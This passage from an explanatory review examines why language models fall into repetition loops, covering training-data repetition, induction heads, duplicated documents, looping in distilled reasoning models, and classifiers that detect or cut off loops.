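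Hiding repeated tokens also made the model worse at predicting human text. Perplexity rose by 29% on Wikitext-103 and 33% on the web pages, while hiding random tokens raised it by less than half as much on each. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 300 passages with repeated pairs. Almost half of the repetitions were grammatical, about a quarter were tied to the subject of the text, such as the name of a species, and the rest were stock phrases such as "pair of". When the team hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, only the subject words became noticeably less probable. Models evidently learn to copy because it helps them predict names and terms.

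This is good evidence that learning from repetition contributes to loops, but the random tokens used as a control differ from the repeated pairs in more than repetition. The pairs are made of adjacent tokens and contain many common function words. A better control would use pairs of equally common words that occur only once in the passage.

The experiment also changes what the model can learn from repetition, by making earlier occurrences less useful during training, while leaving the amount of repetition in the data the same. If induction heads cause loops, one would expect the same result, because these heads would develop less. The experiment therefore can't favour an explanation based on data over one based on copying heads. Repetition in the data may cause the heads to form, and the heads may then cause the model to loop.

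### Can one explanation replace the others?

Li and colleagues also argue that three earlier explanations of repetition can be reduced to theirs: high-inflow words, the training objective (maximising the probability of the training text) and self-reinforcement. Each explanation had led to a method that reduces repetition, and Li and colleagues claim that all these methods work by penalising repetition in the training data.

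Their evidence is fairly good for inflow. Merging high-inflow pairs into single tokens, as Fu and colleagues proposed, affected 31.1% of the words in Wikitext-103 and lowered the repetition rate from 47.05% to 41.91%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeated within a passage affected 8.1% of the words and lowered the rate almost as much, to 43.62%. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random raised the rate to 52.41%. Repeated pairs therefore seem to account for most of the benefit of merging, though the full benefit was only about five percentage points.

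The experiment on the training objective used ScaleGrad, which pushes a model towards tokens it has not yet used. The full method penalises every word already in the context and lowered the repetition rate to 12.49%. Penalising only repetitive words, 19% of the total, gave a rate of 17.53%, and penalising a random 19% gave 22.97%.

Li and colleagues point out that applying ScaleGrad to random words worked less well than applying it to repetitive ones, but it still achieved about four-fifths of the reduction. A random fifth of the words should contain only about a fifth of the repetitive ones, so the random version should have been much weaker if ScaleGrad worked mainly by penalising repetition in the data. ScaleGrad more likely discourages the model from predicting words already in the context, whether or not the training text repeats them.

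Li and colleagues also argue that the objective can't be the most important factor, since hiding repeated pairs reduces repetition even with the ordinary objective. The same reasoning could rule out the data as the most important factor, since ScaleGrad reduced repetition nearly as much without changing the data. It also raised perplexity less (to 24.72). Both arguments depend on loops having one main cause, and fail if loops require both repetitive data and an objective that rewards copying it.

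The case that repetitive data causes self-reinforcement is weaker still. DITTO, the method of Xu and colleagues, penalises repetition in artificial passages that the researchers add to the data, so it is hard to describe as penalising the repetition that was already there. It also lowered the repetition rate only to 44.24% in this comparison, which leaves little success to explain. Li and colleagues support the claim by noting that subject words are usually more probable at their second appearance, and by printing examples in which the model trained with hidden pairs avoids endless loops. They did not test the claim directly by pasting copies of a sentence into that model's context and measuring the probabilities.

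The successful methods may all work by making a model less likely to copy. Some change what it can learn from repeated words, and others change which predictions the objective rewards.

### Repeated words and duplicated documents

All these experiments concern words that recur within a passage. A dataset can also contain the same document many times, which has a very different effect. The copies usually end up in different training sequences, so a model processing one copy can't attend to another. It can predict the text better only by memorising it.

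In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, researchers at Anthropic trained models of up to 800 million parameters on mostly unique text plus a small part repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made the largest model perform like one with about half as many parameters. The damage was smaller when they repeated more data fewer times or less data more often. They suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorise the repeated part but needs much of its capacity to do so.

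A rough calculation shows why training would favour memorisation even when it makes a model much worse on new text. Suppose an 800-million-parameter model has an average loss of 2.0, and a model half its size has a loss of 2.2. If the larger model memorises a tenth of its data perfectly and only matches the smaller one on the rest, its average loss falls slightly, to 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98.

Repeated data harmed copying most, as measured by the loss on 11 copies of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. When 3% of training tokens came from the repeated part and the number of repeats was the most harmful, models did as badly on this test as models with a third of their parameters. On ordinary text, the damage was equivalent to having at most 15% fewer parameters. Prefix-matching scores, which measure whether heads attend as induction heads do, also fell disproportionately.

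A language model's loss on a paragraph typically falls with each additional copy. In two-layer models with half of their training tokens repeated, duplicated documents could, in the worst case, remove this improvement entirely. This does not prove that such models would loop less, because the test measures prediction of pasted text, not free generation. But it does mean that repetition in the training data can strengthen or weaken copying, depending on whether the repeats are in the same context.

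Training documents that share a format may also contribute to loops, even if they aren't identical. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 3,500 synthetic financial summaries repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit, but a version trained on 1,000 did not. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the sentence structure too well without learning when to stop. The observation is qualitative and the explanation is untested, but it is consistent with the looping having occurred mostly on inputs that resembled the training examples.

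### How much repetition does copying require?

If repetition within a context teaches models to copy, too little of it should prevent induction heads from forming. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested this in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* by training small models on web text with different amounts of repetition. The best induction head was stronger when more training sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens. No induction heads formed when only 30% of sequences contained one.

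They then generated artificial text from the pair statistics of web pages, which let them control two quantities separately. Suppose "South Crater" has occurred and "South" appears again. The frequency is the share of tokens that complete such a return to an earlier word. The reliability is the probability that the same word, here "Crater", follows again. Across 60 models with two layers each, the fitted boundary for induction heads was

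reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

On this curve, the best head's predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5. If 10% of tokens repeat an earlier word, the same word must follow about 37% of the time, rising to about 89% if only 1% of tokens do.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. A count of repeated pairs, such as the one Li and colleagues used to sort their data, does not distinguish these two cases. Repetition alone was also not enough, since no induction heads formed by this measure when each token was independent of the one before it, even with both values at 0.9.

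*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a similar test on real text with a much larger model. The model, which had a billion parameters, was trained on the Pile, but the loss excluded every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair. The excluded tokens, 31.7% of the total, remained in the model's input. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly completed a repeated random sequence in 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 93.5%, so the drop was almost entirely due to which tokens were excluded.

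Only one of the model's 128 attention heads ever scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, while 12 did in the ordinary model. The model also copied less in the text it generated but, as with the hidden pairs, it predicted text less well. Its validation loss after 5,000 steps was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model.

The method removes the tokens that copying would predict correctly and keeps every token that copying would get wrong. This deprives the model of practice at copying and also trains it to avoid repeating a continuation. The training against repetition makes the large effect less surprising, but the result also confirms that models learn to copy from correctly copied tokens in ordinary text.

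### Same data, different models

If the data settled how a model repeats itself, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models using a very simple procedure. The model sees only two tokens, and the program takes the most probable next one:

next token = the most probable token given the last two

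The program then drops the older token and repeats the step. Vera Zúñiga ran this procedure starting from 96 random token pairs per model and counted how many runs ended in a token that kept predicting itself. The Pythia and GPT-Neo families are both transformers trained on the Pile, which makes them the most useful comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Runs ending in a self-repeating token | Runs ending on the most common final token |
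|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.802 | 0.792 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.458 | 0.453 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.365 | 0.406 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.052 | 0.464 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.000 | 0.536 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.036 | 0.594 |

At nearly the same size, the share was 0.432 in Pythia and 0.052 in GPT-Neo. Before running this comparison, Vera Zúñiga had committed to withdrawing the claim if the two models fell into the same class. The newline was the most common final token in six of the seven models. The larger GPT-Neo models reached it more often than most of the Pythia models, but they hardly ever produced another newline after it. Models trained on the same data can therefore reach the same token but differ in whether they keep repeating it.

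The share counts only runs that end in a cycle of a single token, so a low share does not mean that a model loops less. Every run must end in some cycle, because there are finitely many token pairs, so a difference in share is a difference in the kind of cycle. The procedure could produce the crater loop, because no pair of tokens occurs twice in its sentence ("on the" leads to "southern" and "of the" to "northern"). A model that fell into that loop from all 96 starts would score zero.

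The two-token limit also means that the model never sees earlier copies, so the procedure can't detect self-reinforcement. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, also tried longer windows, and with 16 tokens the share fell to zero in four of six models. Putting a fixed nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the window lowered the share from 0.427 to 0.016 in one version of Pythia and raised it from 0.214 to 0.979 in a Falcon model. The contrast between Pythia and GPT-Neo might therefore look quite different with any text before the window.

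Vera Zúñiga also compared the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with a version trained on the Pile after near-duplicate documents were removed. The share fell only slightly, from 0.458 to 0.427. This result is little evidence for or against the argument of Li and colleagues, since removing duplicate documents leaves the repetition within each document in place. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of duplicate documents, because both models trained on about 300 billion tokens and the reduced dataset was smaller, so the second model was trained on much of its data twice.

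The study also tested whether runs end on high-inflow words, as the theory of Fu and colleagues would suggest. Runs seem to end on common words, whatever their inflow. In 12 of the 13 models with usable data, the most common final token was in the top tenth for inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow. Vera Zúñiga therefore compared each final token with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency. Only one of the 13 stood out in this comparison, and the median final token had more inflow than 32% of its matches, when chance would give 50%. This result fits the finding by Li and colleagues that merging random high-inflow pairs does not help.

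Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changes training. Pythia and GPT-Neo may differ in tokenizer, optimiser, training schedule and data order, and any of these could explain the contrast. Among the model families trained on the Pile, only Pythia had many runs that ended in a self-repeating token. The study's only author is an independent researcher, so replication by another group would be especially useful.

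### What data fixes and what it leaves open

Models trained to benefit less from repetition within documents copy less, so this repetition is a cause of copying and probably of many loops. But it does not by itself determine how often a model loops. Trained on the same Wikipedia text, GPT-2 had a repetition rate of 47% under the ordinary objective and 12% under ScaleGrad. Lee and colleagues found that even with the same weights, the first tokens of a loop can determine whether it continues.

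Repetition in the training data also does not explain why a model trained on text with a repetition rate of about 4% writes text with a rate of 47%. To measure how much the data contributes, researchers could rewrite the same documents with more or fewer repeated phrases, keeping subject and length constant, and train two model families on each version. They would then need to count actual loops under several decoding rules. If the rewriting changed the loop rate in one family but hardly in the other, neither the data nor the model alone would explain the loops.

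## Why do reasoning models still loop?

Reasoning models write far more text per answer than the models in most of these experiments. Pipis and colleagues let theirs write up to 30,000 tokens for one mathematics problem, while Holtzman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 after 200. Length alone gives loops more chances to start. If a model had a 1 in 50,000 chance of falling into a permanent loop at each token, about 1% of its 500-token answers would end in a loop, compared with about 45% of its 30,000-token answers.

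The training text is also different because it is full of passages that restate the problem, check a step, or abandon an approach and start again, all of which lead back to something already written. Such steps often achieve little. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites an analysis in which models spent much of their reasoning on checks that rarely caught an error. When researchers suppressed the checks, the models used 20.3% fewer tokens.

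In tests by Pipis and colleagues, the reasoning versions of Qwen and Phi-4 looped a lot, while the chat versions hardly looped. But chat models also write shorter answers, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the training text and how much from length.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, training a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher". Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. The table shows some results at temperature 0.

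| Model | Parameters | Answers that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. The effect of difficulty is consistent with this explanation. The smaller OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones. Phi-4-reasoning, by contrast, looped more on easy problems, because it often found the answer and then kept announcing that it would present it.

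Size can't fully explain looping, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped about nine times as often as QwQ, which has the same number of parameters. The two models were trained differently, and the study did not test R1-Distill-Qwen's own teacher. Looping fell in all nine models as the temperature rose, and largely disappeared at high temperatures. But OpenThinker3 still wrote much longer answers than QwQ, so its reasoning was still flawed.

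### A step that is too hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial maze to study how learning errors could cause loops. A start node leads to a root with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and has to write a route. Every node except the root has only one way forward, so choosing the branch is the only difficult step.

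The training routes move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned this perfectly would always move forward under greedy decoding. But earlier work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had shown that transformers fail to learn the first step in such mazes, even though they easily learn the later ones. A model that can't tell the branches apart does best in training by dividing the 0.7 equally:

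probability of each branch = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

Jumping back to the start is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3. It is now the most likely single move, so greedy decoding goes from the start to the root and back again. With these probabilities, three branches are enough to cause the loop, since each branch then gets 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

The trained transformers behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding they reached the goal in only 5.48% of mazes, although choosing a branch at random would succeed in 20%. Shortening the branches, which made the first step easier to learn, almost eliminated the loops.

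A higher temperature hides this cause without removing it. Sampling lets the model leave the root, but the model still gives the correct branch much too little probability. In a version where the training routes sometimes tried wrong branches, the model's routes at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, versus 24.6 for a perfect learner, and the model reached the goal within the length limit only 72% of the time.

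One of OpenThinker3's loops looks similar. The problem involves twelve letters paired into six two-letter words, and the model kept restating that each word is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations from each model. At temperature 0.7, 34 of QwQ's continuations contained a useful insight into the problem, compared with one of OpenThinker3's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8. GPT-5 judged the continuations, so the exact counts are less reliable than the large difference between them.

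### Small preferences that persist

Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In a second version of the maze, each training route follows a random branch to its end and returns to the start if the branch is wrong. The correct probability is 0.2 for each branch. A trained model comes close but might give one branch 0.21, and if the same branch gets the highest probability on every visit, greedy decoding never tries another.

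The preferences did persist. The model's top choice at the root was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, and its second choice was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding didn't follow the second choice, so the persistence can't come only from the model copying its last move. On average, the model visited its favourite branch almost 12 times, and it reached the goal in 44% of mazes.

Raising the temperature works much better here. At the positive temperatures tested, the model reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 its routes were as long as the teacher's. The small preferences remain, but sampling makes them harmless.

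It is debatable whether this is a learning error, because even a perfect learner would have five equally likely branches, and a program that always picked the first in a tie would loop forever. The deeper problem is that the training routes don't favour untried branches. When Pipis and colleagues changed the routes to make visited branches slightly less likely, greedy decoding reached the goal every time and never revisited a branch.

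The two causes can also combine. In a maze with ten branches, the teacher chose the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Once the model has tried a wrong branch, it can recognise that branch but can't tell the other nine apart. Its best estimate is then 0.125 for the failed branch and (1 − 0.125)/9 ≈ 0.097 for each of the others. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the only branch already shown to be wrong. This may be how a model comes to repeat a failed argument even though its teacher would usually have moved on.

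### Loops without rising probabilities

In the first maze, the model looped even though the probability of jumping back to the start stayed roughly constant or fell from one visit to the next. A model can therefore loop under greedy decoding without self-reinforcement.

Pipis and colleagues then replaced one in a thousand training routes with a route that looped forever. This was enough to make the probability of jumping back rise towards 1 as the model looped. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns to the start increased from 6 to 34. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, after the team fixed an error in how they trained the maze models. A model that has seen a few endless loops can learn that text that has already looped usually keeps looping.

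A tiny amount of looping text in real training data is therefore a plausible source of self-reinforcement, though the maze doesn't show that it is the source in language models. Some developers already remove such text. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a filter that removes training examples in which a search agent gets stuck repeating the same tool call.

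### Loops of sentences and loops of digits

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks, to provoke loops. Three of the seven task types require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are logic and planning problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi or a puzzle about a circle of people who each either lie or tell the truth. The researchers counted repeated sentences as statement loops and repeated digits as numerical loops. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which models looped at temperatures 0.1, 0.6 and 1.

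| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4 → 44.9 → 3.9 | 30.6 → 17.1 → 14.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4 → 36.0 → 2.2 | 21.4 → 14.0 → 11.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 → 4.3 → 0.9 | 33.4 → 26.4 → 18.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33.4 → 13.4 → 9.0 | 19.7 → 27.8 → 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model | 1.1 → 0.6 → 0.4 | 50.2 → 24.8 → 18.9 |

Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, while numerical loops were common in models of every kind. A temperature of 1 prevented most statement loops but far fewer numerical ones, and Phi-4-reasoning produced more numerical loops as the temperature rose. Temperature was not the only change, because the higher-temperature settings also allowed more candidate tokens. All the open models ran with a mild repetition penalty and might have looped more without it.

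The loop rates for numerical tasks probably count some correct answers as loops. One task printed in the paper asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and Duan and colleagues counted any repeated run of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop. The paper doesn't report how many tasks have this problem.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. But at temperature 0.6, the combined loop rate of the R1-Distill-Qwen models fell with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it stayed between 27% and 31%. The effect of size may therefore depend on the model family.

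### Repeated ideas before repeated wording

Before a statement loop becomes exact, the model often repeats the same ideas in different words. Duan and colleagues averaged the last layer's vectors over each sentence and used these averages to sort a text's sentences into 200 clusters. In the examples they plotted from two models, the text began cycling through the same few clusters well before any sentence recurred word for word.

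They describe this as circular meaning, but the clusters may partly reflect tone. One contains "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", which serve a similar function but express different ideas. The plots show that the text became monotonous before it became identical. They are less convincing evidence that the model was repeating an argument than the traces that Pipis and colleagues printed.

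The attention evidence has a similar weakness. Words such as "But" and "Wait" received an unusually large share of attention just before loops began, even when Duan and colleagues excluded the first tokens and the latest 128. They conclude that attention to these words drives the loops. But the words were also more frequent then, and more copies of a word will usually attract more total attention. Showing a causal effect would require an intervention that reduces attention to these words.

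Once a statement loop was established, the vectors for the same word in successive cycles became almost identical. Simple classifiers could use these vectors to tell looping text from normal text with over 99% accuracy. This is unsurprising because the tenth copy of a sentence has nearly the same text before it as the ninth.

Predicting a loop before it starts is harder and more useful. Duan and colleagues gave each new sentence i a classifier score xᵢ and added up how far the scores exceeded their normal level r:

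Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

An alarm went off if S stayed above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it went off before 64 to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24 to 34% of outputs that never looped.

That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 outputs would loop, an alarm that catches 74% of loops with a false alarm rate of 24% would correctly warn of 37 loops and wrongly interrupt 228 normal outputs. Some of the correct warnings may also be due to chance, since any alarm before a loop counts as early detection.

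### Detecting useless repetition as the model writes

Detection works better once the repetition has begun. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) split reasoning texts at blank lines and counted a passage as useless repetition if a separate model rated it at least 0.99 similar to an earlier one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 72.7% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's passages met this test at temperature 0, and 25.3% did at temperature 0.6.

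They report that models rarely escape once such repetition takes hold. That is true at temperature 0, where 82 to 98% of the passages after that point were repeats, depending on the benchmark. At temperature 0.6, only 14% of the 7-billion-parameter model's later passages were repeats on AIME problems, and 43% on GPQA-Diamond. Either the model often escaped the repetition, or it kept repeating itself in wording too varied for the test to detect.

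Xie and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, which computes a single weighted sum, on the last layer's vector at each blank line. For this model, it recognised repetitive passages with 90 to 94% accuracy at temperature 0. At temperature 0.6, the accuracy was 78% on AIME problems and at least 88% on the other three benchmarks. The result is evidence that the vectors contain information about repetition, which is a narrower claim than the researchers' description of trapped models as "self-aware". It doesn't show that later computations use that information. The training labels marked everything after the onset of repetition as repetitive, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise late positions in a text.

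The classifier is useful regardless of what the vectors mean. After two repetitive passages in a row, the program cuts the text and adds a prompt to finish the answer. At temperature 0, this reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's average output on GPQA-Diamond from 12,974 tokens to 6,027, while accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%, so more than half of the text generated at this temperature had contributed very little to the answers. At temperature 0.6, it reduced the token count by 14% and left accuracy unchanged. Some outputs started looping again after the cut.

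### Loop rates in models from 2026

A brief search found published looping rates for 2026 models only for open ones, most of them small. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* reports that Qwen3.5-4B looped on 22.9% of hard reasoning prompts under greedy decoding. An early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B looped on 10.2%.

Liquid AI's method finds the first token of the first repeat and trains the model to prefer other plausible tokens at that position. After this training, the rates fell to 1% and 1.4%, according to the company's own figures. The company also warns that training for too long can create new loops.

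Of the loops that Liquid AI collected from LFM2.5-2.6B, only about 8% started with "Alternatively", "Wait" or "But", while 11% started with "the". Words of hesitation may be common before a loop without being the first words of the repeated text.

After this training, both models scored best at low temperatures and got worse near 1. Liquid AI concludes that high temperatures had helped mainly by preventing loops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that another model's looping fell from 15.74% to 0.36% over several stages of training, which included choosing non-looping answers over looping ones and penalising repeated phrases. vLLM's guide to running that model, *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking*, relays a recommended temperature of 0.05, with a mild repetition penalty. So not all reasoning models need high temperatures to avoid loops.

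These results also show that training can prevent verbatim loops without teaching the model the hard step in a problem. But Liquid AI's detector for LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5-4B looked for a section of text repeated at least four times, so it would miss a model that kept revisiting an argument in new words. This could have happened, because runs of unresolved self-correction became more common when Lazaridis and colleagues edited Gemma 4 to loop less. Still, the higher scores that Liquid AI reports suggest that many of the answers that no longer looped reached a conclusion.

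### Is a loop of meaning the same failure?

Another OpenThinker3 trace shows both kinds of repetition. The task was to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, and repeated the same mistaken argument several more times. It left that loop by making a different mistake. Later it began listing sums of three digits and repeated "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no" until the end.

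Pipis and colleagues had QwQ, a stronger model, continue the weaker model's text from two points. QwQ corrected the mistake in all five greedy continuations from the first contradiction, but got stuck in all five from the start of the final loop. The weaker model's text was enough to make QwQ loop, as one would expect if repetition in the context had replaced the original difficulty as the cause.

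This suggests that a loop of meaning can begin as a separate failure, in which the model can't find or doesn't choose a step that makes progress, and then become a verbatim loop as similar sentences accumulate. This is compatible with Ivgi and colleagues' view that models repeat themselves when they lack knowledge. Not every loop begins this way, since numerical loops can start directly from repeated digits.

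Self-reinforcement doesn't require exact copies, so the boundary is less clear than this sequence implies. Yan and colleagues found that even a few fixed words among random ones made each other more probable. Some induction heads also match words with their translations. A paraphrased argument could therefore already be making the next paraphrase more likely.

Researchers could separate the two effects by taking a text in which a model has repeated a failed argument five times and replacing the first four attempts with unrelated text of the same length. If the model still repeated the argument as often, the likely cause would be the difficulty of the next step. If it moved on, the earlier attempts must have caused the repetition. Rewording those attempts instead of replacing them would then show how much of their effect depends on shared wording.
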